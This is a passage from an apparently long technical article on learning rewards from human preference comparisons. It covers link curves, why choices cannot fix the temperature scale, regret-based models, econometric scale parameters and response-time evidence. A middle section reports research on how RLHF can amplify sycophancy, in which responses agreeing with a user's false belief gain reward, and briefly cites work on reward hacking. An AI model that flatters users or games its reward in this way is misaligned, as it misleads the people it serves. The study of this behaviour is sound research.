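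Most reward learners avoid these difficulties by assuming a particular curve. The main alternative to the logistic link is Thurstone's normal link, which follows from normally distributed errors in the perceived returns. A third, the Laplace link, follows from errors with an exponential distribution. Each converts a frequency into a gap, measured in a noise unit of its own:

| Choice frequency | Gap, logistic | Gap, normal | Gap, Laplace |
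|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 3.91 |
| 99% gap divided by 75% gap | 4.2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The columns use different units, so only ratios within a column are meaningful. The logistic gap is 1.60 times the normal one at a frequency of 55%, 1.63 times at 75% and 1.71 times at 90%, so switching between the two curves in that range mostly changes the scale. At 99% the factor is 1.98, and switching also changes the relative sizes of the gaps.

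The assumed form of the noise can change an agent's decisions. Suppose raters prefer a win to a safe outcome 75% of the time and the safe outcome to a loss 99% of the time. An agent that maximizes expected reward should give up the safe outcome for a gamble between the win and the loss only if the chance of winning is high enough to offset the larger drop in reward from losing. That threshold is 80.7% with the logistic link, 77.5% with the normal link, and 84.9% with the Laplace link. If the chance of winning were 79%, an agent trained with the normal link would gamble, while agents trained on the same answers with the other two links would not.

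Could the answers show which curve is right? Each curve makes its own prediction about chains. If raters prefer A to B and B to C equally often, the predicted frequency of A over C is:

| Frequency of each step | Logistic | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

The predictions are so close that, even if the 75% frequencies were known exactly, it would take about 2,800 comparisons of A with C for the difference between 90.0% and 91.1% to reach two standard errors. If the known frequencies were 90% instead of 75%, it would take about 1,000 comparisons to separate the two predictions to the same degree. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recalls that Luce found the logistic and normal predictions for pairs virtually identical, and that all three curves fitted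 a large set of pair comparisons published in 1969 very well.

With unlimited data, the link curve can be recovered up to a horizontal stretch. Yellott considers models in which each perceived value has an independent error drawn from the same distribution, and shows that two such models allow exactly the same sets of pair frequencies only if one link curve is a stretched copy of the other. The amount of stretch is again the scale, which the frequencies don't determine.

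### Which errors produce the logistic curve

Gumbel errors in the perceived returns lead to the logistic link, but Yellott shows that other error distributions do too. The mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, with its long tail on the other side, gives the same link because reversing the sign of both errors does not change the distribution of their difference. Yellott also cites a construction by Laha, whose formula fills at least a page and which he says nobody would be tempted to use as a theory of choice. An error that shifts both perceived returns equally cancels out of the comparison, so it can have any distribution.

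If the errors are independent, only the Gumbel distribution agrees with Boltzmann choice when the rater compares three options at a time. Take trajectories A, B and C with returns of 3T, 2T and 0. Gumbel errors and mirrored Gumbel errors give the same frequencies for every pair. But a rater choosing the best of all three picks C 3.5% of the time with Gumbel errors and 1.0% of the time with mirrored ones.

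The normal link is an exception, because pair comparisons alone would be enough to identify the noise. Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent errors is normal, both errors must be normal.

This ambiguity doesn't affect a learner that uses only pairs, because every error distribution that yields the logistic link gives the same reward gaps from the same choice frequencies. It matters when someone uses the learned rewards to predict choices from larger sets.

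### Occasional random answers

With the allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers in 10% of comparisons, the probability of choosing the better clip is

p = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)),

where Δ is the reward gap. This curve, with its ceiling of 95%, lies between the logistic link and the wrong-button rater. As T approaches zero it becomes a step from 5% to 95%, which is constant error at a rate of 5%.

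Suppose raters really behave like this and a learner fits the plain logistic link instead. For a single pair with plenty of answers, it would infer the following gaps:

| True gap divided by T | Choice frequency | Gap inferred with the plain logistic link, divided by T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The learned reward gap between two directly compared trajectories cannot exceed T log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94 T. Small gaps shrink by about a tenth and large ones are compressed towards this limit, so a crash that is ten times as bad as a late delivery appears little more than three times as bad. Choosing another T cannot correct this, because it multiplies every gap by the same factor and leaves the distorted ratios unchanged.

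Inferred gaps added along a longer chain of comparisons can exceed the ceiling, but the total is then inconsistent with the direct comparison. For true gaps of 1 and 2, the inferred gaps are 0.89 and 1.68, which add up to 2.56, while a direct comparison across the full gap of 3 gives 2.28. With enough data, the additivity test can therefore detect random answers.

The opposite mistake is to allow for random answers that raters do not give. If the plain logistic model is true and the better clip wins 93% of the time, the gap is 2.59 T, but a learner with the 10% allowance infers 3.78 T. If the better clip wins 97% of the time, no finite gap fits, and the estimate grows until something else in the training stops it. The right allowance can be determined only from pairs with very large gaps, where the frequency levels off.

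### Regret in place of return

The curve may be right while its input is wrong. All the models so far assume that raters compare the returns of two fragments, and Knox and colleagues proposed that raters compare regret instead. Let V(s) be the highest return that an agent can still collect from state s onwards. In an environment without chance, and without discounting, the regret of a fragment is

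V(first state) − (return of the fragment + V(last state)).

The regret of a fragment is the return that its behaviour loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The regret model keeps the logistic function, but the log-odds of A over B are the regret of B minus the regret of A, all divided by T.

The two models can make very different predictions about the same clips. Suppose a robot in a grid gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a return of −2, so the return model predicts a 50% split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second leaves the robot seven steps from the goal, which lowers its best possible total from −5 to −9, a regret of 4. With T = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of answers favour the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage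 from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips with equal returns to motivate the regret model. According to the paper, the two models coincide when both clips start in the same state, involve no chance and run to the end of the episode.

Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described people's answers better than the return model in many evaluations, and led to better learned rewards. They also found that the change in V over a clip carries information about human preferences that is missing from the return. The comparisons came from simple tasks, and the researchers left tests in deep reinforcement learning to future work.

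If raters judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by return, it recovers the optimal advantage instead of the reward function. The optimal advantage measures how much worse each action is than the best action in the same state. In the grid, every step towards the goal gets 0 and every step away gets −2, although the true reward is −1 for both. An agent that picks the action with the highest learned value in each state still behaves optimally, which may be why the mistake often goes unnoticed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains one of its own results this way. After researchers had trained people to judge by regret, a learner that assumed returns still found reward functions that performed well. But the advantage depends on where the goal is. If the goal moves, a robot that follows the learned values goes to the old place, while a reward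 of −1 per step until the goal would still be correct.

### Bradley–Terry fits when no Bradley–Terry model is true

Pukdee and colleagues measure how far a fitted Bradley–Terry model is from the true choice probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a pair with true probability p and fitted probability q, it is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and the fit minimizes its average over all the comparisons in the data. If no rewards can make it zero for every pair, the fit accepts errors on rarely shown pairs to reduce errors on common ones.

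The wrong-button rater makes the consequence easy to calculate. Three trajectories A, B and C, ranked in that order, give frequencies of 90% for all three pairs. The best Bradley–Terry fit spaces them evenly, whatever their true returns, but the spacing depends on which pairs the researcher shows:

| Pairs shown | Learned gap between neighbours, divided by T | Predicted frequency of A over C |
|---|---|---|
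| A with B and B with C, equally often | 2.20 | 99% |
| All three pairs equally often | 1.63 | 96% |
| A with C ten times as often as each other pair | 1.18 | 91% |

The rater behaves identically in every row, and the learned gap nearly doubles from the bottom row to the top.

Assuming the wrong form of noise can also change which kind of behaviour receives the higher average reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study language model responses that agree with a user's false belief and responses that correct it. They use the learner's link to convert the choice probability for each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response into a reward gap. If that link is the true one, agreeing responses get the higher average reward exactly when the average gap is positive.

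They give a counterexample showing that this equivalence can fail when the Bradley–Terry model is false. The direction is still guaranteed if the average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on these pairs, and all true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. For an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 5% and 95%, the log-odds must average more than 0.42, which corresponds to a 60% preference for agreement if all pairs are alike. The bound is weak when some choices are nearly certain.

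Near-certain choices also make the average reward gap sensitive to the link. Suppose raters compare one agreeing response with each of ten corrections. The agreeing response beats each of the first nine 61% of the time and loses to the tenth 99% of the time. Either link can fit these ten frequencies perfectly. Under the logistic link, the agreeing response's reward minus the correction's averages −0.06, so the corrections have the higher average reward. Under the normal link the average is +0.02, so the agreeing response has the higher reward. Comparisons among the corrections could in principle distinguish the links, but the tenth correction would beat each of the others 99.4% of the time under the logistic link and 99.5% under the normal link, and telling these apart would take several thousand answers.

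## Why choices alone cannot separate reward size from rater consistency

To convert log-odds into units of reward, a learner needs to know T, and the rater's choices can never supply it.

The proof is short. Take a rater with reward function R and temperature T, multiply every reward by a positive number c, and multiply the temperature by c as well. Each return is a sum of rewards, so it also grows by the factor c, and the probability of preferring A to B becomes

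1 / (1 + exp(−(cG(A) − cG(B)) / (cT))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)) / T)).

The factor cancels for every pair of trajectories, so (R, T) and (cR, cT) give any set of answers the same probability, no matter which pairs the researcher shows or how many answers come in. Conversely, if two combinations of reward and temperature give the same probabilities for all choices, they also give the same log-odds, and therefore the same reward gaps divided by temperature. So choices identify only R/T, up to the constants and shaping terms that comparisons leave open anyway.

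Other question formats do not separate reward size from rater consistency either. When raters choose from a larger set, the Boltzmann probabilities still depend only on returns divided by T. The expected returns of lotteries also scale by c. Regret does too, because the best attainable return scales by c. The factor c still cancels if the model assumes that raters answer a fixed share of comparisons at random.

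Suppose Ana, Bea and Carl rate the coffee robot. Bea has the same temperature as Ana but cares twice as much about every outcome. Carl cares as much as Ana but is twice as consistent.

| Rater | Returns for spilled, late, on time | T | Prefers late to spilled | Prefers on time to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 2, 3 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| Bea | 0, 4, 6 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| Carl | 0, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 98% | 88% |

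The answers show that Bea and Carl both differ from Ana, but no comparison of trajectories can distinguish Bea from Carl. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same equivalence for simulated raters, where doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference in return. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds of a correct label, so raters who label a pair correctly 90% of the time (9 to 1) would then do so 75% of the time (3 to 1).

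Xing derives a local version for a single comparison with an unknown gap Δ and an unknown rationality coefficient β = 1/T. The Fisher information about the two numbers is then a matrix, p(1 − p) times

| | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| **Δ** | β² | βΔ |
| **β** | βΔ | Δ² |

Its determinant is β²Δ² − (βΔ)² = 0, so the data contain no information about a change that raises the gap by a small percentage and lowers β by the same percentage. A Bayesian learner can still report a definite value for T, but only because its prior favoured some values over others. The answers leave the prior odds unchanged among combinations with the same R/T.

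### The scale parameter in econometrics

Econometricians face this problem whenever they fit a logit model, which is Boltzmann choice with utilities built from measured attributes. The utility of a travel route might be one coefficient times the minutes it takes plus another times its cost. A "scale parameter" μ, equal to 1/T, multiplies the utility. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, shows that data identify only the product of μ with each coefficient, which is why researchers usually set μ to 1. He adds that μ still exists even though the data cannot identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. For instance, if 88% of people in a survey prefer a product, only 73% will choose it in a shop where their preferences are the same but the noise is twice as large.

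Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, brought the point to marketing research, where they found few people recognized it. They explain that two groups with identical utilities can produce coefficients of different sizes because their error variances differ. Suppose one survey gives −0.04 per minute and −0.06 per unit of cost, and another gives −0.02 and −0.03. The people in the second survey may care half as much about both time and money, or their answers may be twice as noisy. Swait and Louviere proposed a test of relative scaling that runs on standard software. In a common form of such a test, the researcher fits the two data sets separately, then fits them together with the same coefficients up to one free scaling factor, and checks whether the joint fit is significantly worse. If it isn't, the data are consistent with proportional coefficients, but the test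 cannot determine whether the scaling factor comes from a difference in noise or in strength of preference.

Later researchers tried to estimate how much of the variation between people lies in scale and how much in taste. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) describes the view that motivated them, which is that much of the apparent difference between consumers is a pure scale effect, with some people choosing more randomly than others. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that choices cannot support this conclusion when both scale and taste vary at random between people.

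Hess and Rose use 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. They first fitted a plain logit model, which gave everyone the same coefficients. They then added a random scale factor that varied from person to person, while keeping the ratio of the time and cost coefficients the same for everyone. This one additional parameter raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 1,121. The improvement is not clear evidence that people differ in consistency. It could also reflect differences in taste, because only the scale factor could vary between people. The implied value of an hour's travel time also fell from about 38 to 9 Danish kroner.

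A fair comparison must give both explanations the same flexibility. Hess and Rose did this with lognormal distributions, whose logarithms are normally distributed, because the product of two independent lognormal variables is also lognormal. In one model, the time and cost coefficients varied between people and could be correlated, with no separate scale factor. In the other, the coefficients varied independently and were both multiplied by a common random factor. Each model had five parameters, and the log-likelihoods were −9,326.70 and −9,326.45. The models are mathematically equivalent here, and the small difference comes from the simulations used to fit them. A person with high coefficients for both time and cost may therefore be unusually consistent or may care unusually much about both.

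Some earlier studies had found that a random scale factor improved the fit even when tastes could vary. They had multiplied normally distributed coefficients by a lognormal factor, which produces a more flexible distribution than normal coefficients alone. When Hess and Rose did the same with the Danish data, log-likelihood rose by 307, and they argue that the added flexibility can explain such gains. They accept that people may well differ in consistency, but they object to inferring from the choices how much they differ.

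### Games and depression

Choices in strategic games also cannot separate reward size from consistency, even though each player's behaviour depends on the other's. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study how to infer payoffs from play in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In their model, each player makes Boltzmann choices in response to the other's actual mix of moves. Multiplying the payoffs and the temperature by the same number leaves both players' equations unchanged, so the equilibrium stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from their play whether a player is highly rational in a low-stakes game or highly irrational in a high-stakes one.

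In research on depression, the two explanations have different clinical meanings. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed 392 sessions of a task in which people judged whether a cartoon face had a long or a short mouth. Correct answers earned a reward 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% for the other, so people gradually came to favour the answer rewarded more often. Depression and anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, lowered people's sensitivity to reward more than their speed of learning. The data can separate the two because speed determines how quickly the answers shift, while sensitivity determines where they settle. But Huys and colleagues point out that a higher temperature has exactly the same effect as a lower sensitivity in their model. The task therefore cannot distinguish a patient who cares less about rewards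 from one who cares just as much but chooses less consistently.

### Conventions for the unit of reward

Since choices depend only on R/T, a researcher can fix the unit by convention. Suppose coffee deliveries differ in delay, spills and price, and the log-odds of preferring a delivery fall by 0.3 for each minute of delay, 2.4 for a spill and 0.6 for each euro. Four conventions turn these numbers into penalties:

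| Convention | Minute of delay | Spill | Euro | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T equals 1 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Squares of the weights sum to 1 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| A euro counts as 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

In every row, a spill is as bad as eight minutes of delay, and 71% of the time the rater prefers a delivery that is five minutes late to an equally priced one that is on time but spilled. The ranking of deliveries and the best policy for an agent that maximizes expected return also stay the same. Statements such as "a spill lowers the reward by 2.4" or "the temperature is 0.4" have no meaning unless the convention is stated with them.

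Virk and colleagues fix the length of the vector of payoff weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) instead of setting the temperature T to 1. If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor. With a true length of 5 and a true temperature of 2, a researcher who assumes a length of 1 gets a temperature of 0.4, but the ratios between the weights are still correct. Practitioners sometimes divide learned rewards by their standard deviation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this amounts to rescaling an effective temperature.

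*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes each user's reward weights sum to one because it uses them as proportions for mixing models. The method trains between 16 and 29 versions of a model, each specialized in one kind of reward, and averages their parameters in those proportions to suit the user. It infers the weights and the temperature T together. If b is the list of weights divided by T, then T is 1 divided by the sum of the entries in b, and each weight is its entry divided by that sum.

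Only one such convention can be adopted without restricting the choice probabilities the model allows. Shen and colleagues scale the differences between outputs so that, with weights that sum to one, the reward gap always lies between −1 and 1. Setting T to 1 as well would confine every choice probability to between 27% and 73%, so the model could not fit a user who answers more decisively.

Some conventions also depend on the units the researcher chooses for the attributes. If the robot's delay is measured in hours instead of minutes, its coefficient is 18 instead of 0.3. Under the convention that the squared weights sum to 1, T then falls from 0.40 to 0.055, although the rater has not changed. Measuring reward in money avoids this problem, because a temperature of 1.67 euros is the same amount as 167 cents.

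Money is a poor unit for comparing raters who differ in how much it matters to them. Suppose Dora has the same log-odds coefficients as the first rater for delay and spills, but only 0.3 per euro. For Dora, a spill is as bad as losing 8 euros, compared with 4 for the first rater. Dora's temperature in euros is also twice as high, at 3.33 instead of 1.67, so Dora seems twice as noisy. If T is instead set to 1 for both raters, they are equally noisy and Dora cares half as much about money. Hess and Rose point out that the coefficient on cost is the product of the scale parameter and the person's sensitivity to cost, so it does not measure scale alone.

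### What several raters can and cannot reveal about each other

If all raters share one reward function, their choices determine the ratios between their temperatures. *Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses this assumption to estimate the ratios between raters' levels of rationality without separate calibration data. Carl's log-odds are twice Ana's for every pair, so if they share a reward function, Carl's temperature is half of Ana's. His could be 0.5 and hers 1, or his 5 and hers 10.

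If Ana and Carl instead share a temperature, the same answers imply that Carl's reward gaps are twice as large as Ana's. Both could also differ, with Carl's gaps 1.5 times as large as Ana's and his temperature 0.75 times as large. Collecting more choices cannot show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same choice frequencies.

Choices can refute only one of the two assumptions, that raters share a reward function. If Ana's log-odds for two pairs are 2 and 1 and another rater's are 2 and 3, no ratio of temperatures can reconcile them, so the raters must differ in the relative strengths of their preferences. But a shared temperature with separate reward functions fits any group whose members each follow the Bradley–Terry model, so choices can never show that raters differ in noise.

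Even proportional coefficients may be weak evidence that two groups share rewards. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 pairs of samples in which one group had definite preferences and the other chose at random. They found that a researcher could wrongly conclude that the groups shared preferences and differed only in scale. This can happen because the random group's coefficients are all close to zero, and any set of preferences fits them if the noise is large enough. Davis and colleagues add that the conclusions can depend on which group is the baseline, with a scale factor of 1, so they recommend reporting rescaled coefficients for every group.

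Researchers have since applied the econometric model to language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) multiplies a shared reward function by a factor that varies with the rater's circumstances, and interprets this factor as the rater's rationality or expertise. The factor could equally represent how much the rater cares. The interpretation as rationality comes from assuming that raters share a reward function, which fixes the size of the rewards for everyone.

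An external measure of the gap can justify such an interpretation. The true gaps are known in the tilted-bar data that Xing reanalysed. The log-odds per step of difference in angle ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another, so their temperatures, measured in steps, differed by a factor of six. Even in these data, each participant's temperature combines attention, effort and eyesight. When raters compare deliveries or essays, there is usually no external measure of the gap.

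### When the form of irrationality is also unknown

All these results assume that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model and that only the temperature is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", meaning any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases and limitations. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question.

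One might hope to exclude such planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Since the two together determine the behaviour, no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

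- The person has no preferences, and the planner always produces this behaviour.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do, and the planner maximizes the immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they happen to do, and the planner minimizes the immediate reward.

A realistic account, in which the person has real goals and specific biases, needs a longer program. Reversing the signs in that account produces another of similar length, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

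The reversal has a simple counterpart in the Bradley–Terry model. If T could be negative, −R with temperature −T would give the same probabilities as R with T, and the learner could not tell a rater who tends to pick the better trajectory from one who tends to pick the worse. The requirement that T be positive excludes this possibility, but it is an assumption about the rater, which the answers cannot confirm. Xing proves similar results for models in which the temperature varies between pairs. Together they show how the ambiguity grows as the assumptions weaken:

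| What may vary | Rewards that fit the same answers |
|---|---|
| One positive T for all pairs | All positive multiples of R |
| One T of either sign | All positive and negative multiples of R |
| A different positive T for each pair | All rewards that give the compared items the same ranking |
| A different T and a different bias for each pair | All rewards |

For example, Ana's answers about the coffee robot also fit returns of 0 for spilled, 1 for late and 100 for on time, in place of 0, 2 and 3. T would then have to be 0.5 for late against spilled, 99 for on time against late, and 33 for on time against spilled. The difference between a late and an on-time delivery may be enormous but very hard to notice in the clips. Xing distinguishes such comparisons, which are hard because the difference is hidden, from those that are hard because the returns are close.

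Armstrong and Mindermann see no problem with the freedom to multiply rewards by a positive number, because it does not change the order of preference. They worry instead that a learner with no assumptions about the planner could choose almost any goal. Whatever policy it follows, the return lost under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest loss possible. To address this, they propose adding normative assumptions about the person that observation cannot supply. They note that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people already share such assumptions.

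The Bradley–Terry model with a single positive temperature is a strong assumption of this kind, and it reduces the ambiguity to one number. The drawback, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out, is that the model treats every departure from the rewards as uniform random noise instead of systematic bias. If a rater likes confident answers regardless of their quality, the learner adds that preference to the reward. Xing shows that such a bias, if it adds a fixed bonus to each item, fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so even unlimited data would not reveal it.

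### Is there a fact that choices leave out?

One can define the strength of a preference as the log-odds of the choice. Under this definition, Bea and Carl have equally strong preferences, and there is no further fact about which of them cares more. The definition uses only what a researcher can observe. It also keeps all the information needed to predict the same raters' choices, and all that an agent needs if its only aim is to maximize expected return.

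But defining how much raters care by the log-odds of their choices has awkward consequences. If a tired rater's log-odds are half what they were in the morning, this definition implies that the rater now cares half as much about spilled coffee. If raters cannot spot an error in a fluent text and split evenly between that text and a correct version, it implies that the error does not matter to them.

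A defender could reply that only choices made under good conditions count, when raters are rested and informed. Xing defines the reward in a related way, as the evaluation a person would give after processing all the relevant information. But better conditions create a new problem for anyone who defines strength by log-odds. As raters consider each pair more carefully, they make fewer mistakes, and at the limit they choose the better option every time. The log-odds then become infinite and only the ranking remains. The definition therefore needs attentive raters who still make some mistakes, and it offers no principle for deciding how attentive they should be.

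Choice frequencies may instead reflect an intensity that exists independently of them. Swait and Louviere take a similar view when they write of true parameters that can be identical in two data sets with different error variances. The distinction might also have a biological basis. Huys and colleagues mention a proposal that choice consistency depends on noradrenaline, a chemical messenger in the brain, which would make it physically distinct from reward sensitivity. If one could change without the other, there would be a fact about which had changed in a given patient.

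Anyone who takes this view still has to say what the intensity is measured against. Multiplying Ana's temperature and all of Ana's rewards by 10 changes only the unit, like giving a table's length as 200 centimetres instead of 2 metres. Only comparative questions are meaningful, such as whether Ana cares less than yesterday or is just more tired, and answering them requires a measure other than the choices, such as response times or known stakes.

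The plausibility of a separate intensity also depends on what T represents. If it represents carelessness, raters have settled values but sometimes press the wrong button or miss something in the clip, more often when the gap is small. The noise then comes from the measurement, and it makes sense to ask how large the gap would be without it.

On the econometric reading of the error, T reflects considerations that the learner's model omits, such as how quiet the robot is. If quietness accounts for three quarters of the error variance, adding it to the model halves the error's standard deviation and so roughly halves T. If T is fixed at 1, the rewards for delay and spills roughly double instead, although the rater has not changed. In *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, Robinson and Chase (2017) raise the same concern about patients, that a high temperature may simply reflect behaviour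 the model does not explain.

Finally, tastes can change from one occasion to the next. A rater may value speed highly in the morning and hardly at all in the afternoon. If 73% of answers favour the punctual delivery over the late one, the rater prefers it on 73% of occasions, and the other answers are not mistakes. Defining intensity by choice probability is most natural here, because the rater has no single fixed value from which the answers could deviate.

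How the robot should behave therefore depends on why the rater's choices split 73% to 27%. If the rater is careless, the robot should always deliver on time. If the model omits something, the robot should find out what the rater noticed in the other 27% of cases. If the rater's tastes change, the robot should ask what the rater wants today.

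## Evidence that can separate reward size from rater consistency

A researcher needs evidence other than Bea's choices between trajectories to tell whether she cares more than Ana or is only more consistent. The most direct approach is to watch Bea judge by rewards the researcher already knows.

### Calibration against a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues describe a calibration phase in which a person gives feedback according to a reward function that the researcher supplies. For comparisons, the researcher could hand the rater a sheet of rules, such as one point per metre of progress and minus five for a collision, and ask which of two clips scores higher. Since the gaps are known, only the rationality coefficient β is left to estimate. The researcher picks the β that makes the observed answers most likely, which means maximizing the sum of

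−log(1 + exp(−βΔ))

over all answers, where Δ is the return of the chosen clip minus the return of the rejected one.

Suppose the known reward gap is 2 and the rater answers correctly 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1, so β is 0.5 and the temperature T is 2. The same rater then judges new clips by personal taste and prefers one to another 88% of the time. The log-odds are now 2, and dividing by β gives a reward gap of 4.

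Estimating β well takes many answers. Ghosal and colleagues used four calibration rewards with five answers each. Twenty comparisons with a reward gap of 2 would estimate a β of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.25. Moving β up or down by one standard error changes the inferred gap from 4 to 2.7 or 8, respectively. The questions must also be hard enough for the rater to make some mistakes, because any sufficiently large β fits a set of answers with no mistakes.

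The method assumes that the rater is as consistent about personal values as about the rules on the sheet, which could easily be false. Mistakes in the calibration phase may come from miscounting points, while mistakes about personal values may come from being unsure what one values. If T is 4 for personal values instead of 2, the reward gap implied by the 88% is 8. Repeating the calibration with several reward functions would show whether β is stable across supplied rewards, but applying it to the rater's own values would still be an assumption. Ghosal and colleagues say that they chose the procedure for simplicity rather than practicality, and they mention the alternative of fitting β together with an unknown reward.

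The inferred gap of 4 is measured in points of the calibration task. If the researcher multiplies every number on the sheet by ten and the rater answers as before, the estimated β falls to 0.05 and the inferred gap rises to 40. The unit is therefore arbitrary, but it is the same for all raters, which is enough to distinguish Bea from Carl. With a known gap of 1, Ana and Bea would answer correctly 73% of the time and Carl 88%. These results would show that Carl's more decisive answers about coffee come from greater consistency and Bea's from larger rewards.

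### What response times reveal without a model of the decision

People answer easy questions faster than hard ones. Psychologists have found this for factual questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for matters of taste, such as favourite colours. In *Time Will Tell*, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer use this regularity to prove three theorems about noisy choices. They assume that the rater perceives a gap between two options that varies around the true gap, picks whichever option seems better, and answers faster the larger the perceived gap is in either direction. The curve relating the size of the perceived gap to response time can have any decreasing shape, but it must be the same for all pairs.

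Theorem 1 makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, and it covers cases in which the majority answer can mislead. In one example, a person whose attitude to risk changes from one occasion to the next chooses between a sure prize of 1 and a 5% chance of 20. The person picks the sure prize 60% of the time, but its utility never exceeds the lottery's by more than 0.83, while the lottery's can exceed the sure prize's by as much as 2.3. The lottery's utility is higher by 0.05 on average, so an observer who ranks the options by the majority choice gets the ranking wrong.

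The theorem uses a stricter test than a majority. If A has received at least as many answers as B by every possible deadline, then A's average value is at least as high as B's. Early answers come from large perceived gaps, so if A passes this test, the rater perceives a lead of more than w for A at least as often as for B, for any size w. The average perceived gap therefore cannot favour B. In the lottery example, the fastest answers all favour the lottery, but most answers overall favour the sure prize. Neither option passes, so the observer draws no conclusion, whereas going by the majority would wrongly suggest that the sure prize has the higher average value.

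Theorem 2 also assumes that the noise is symmetric around the true gap, though its shape may still differ from pair to pair. Suppose raters prefer A to C 80% of the time. The perceived gap is then below zero in 20% of answers and, by symmetry, more than twice the true gap in another 20%. This second group is the fastest quarter of the answers for A, so the moment when a quarter of the answers for A have arrived corresponds to a perceived gap of exactly twice the true gap. If raters prefer B to C 60% of the time, the corresponding moment comes when two thirds of the answers for B have arrived. If the first moment is at two seconds and the second at three, the true gap between A and C is larger than the one between B and C, so A is better than B, even though nobody has compared them.

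Theorem 3 assumes that the noise has the same shape for every pair, as in the logistic and normal models, but it does not assume a particular shape. Response times then give exact choice probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose raters prefer B to C 75% of the time. The perceived gap between B and C exceeds the true gap in half of all answers. These answers all favor B, so they make up two thirds of the answers for B. Suppose the slowest of them takes four seconds. If raters prefer A to C 90% of the time, and 80% of the answers for A arrive within four seconds, then raters should prefer A to B 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the time. The logistic link predicts 75% regardless of response times, so comparing A with B directly can test that link.

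None of the three theorems determines the scale. If all returns and perceptual errors are ten times larger, and the curve assigns to each perceived gap the time it previously assigned to a tenth of that gap, every choice and response time stays the same. The researcher also can't use the theorems to compare Bea with Carl, who may have different curves. To make that comparison, the researcher must specify how response time depends on the perceived gap.

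### The drift-diffusion model

The usual model comes from psychology. In the drift-diffusion model, a rater accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better. The balance of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate v per unit of time, while random noise pushes it up and down. The rater answers when the balance reaches a boundary at +a or −a. A high boundary means a cautious rater, who waits for stronger evidence. For noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas

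log(p/(1 − p)) = 2av,

mean time = (a/v) tanh(av),

where p is the probability of choosing the better option and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Without the times, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If the drift v equals the reward gap, T is 1/(2a), so caution makes a rater more consistent.

Two raters can give the same answers at very different speeds:

| Rater | Drift v | Boundary a | Chooses the better option | Mean time |
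|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

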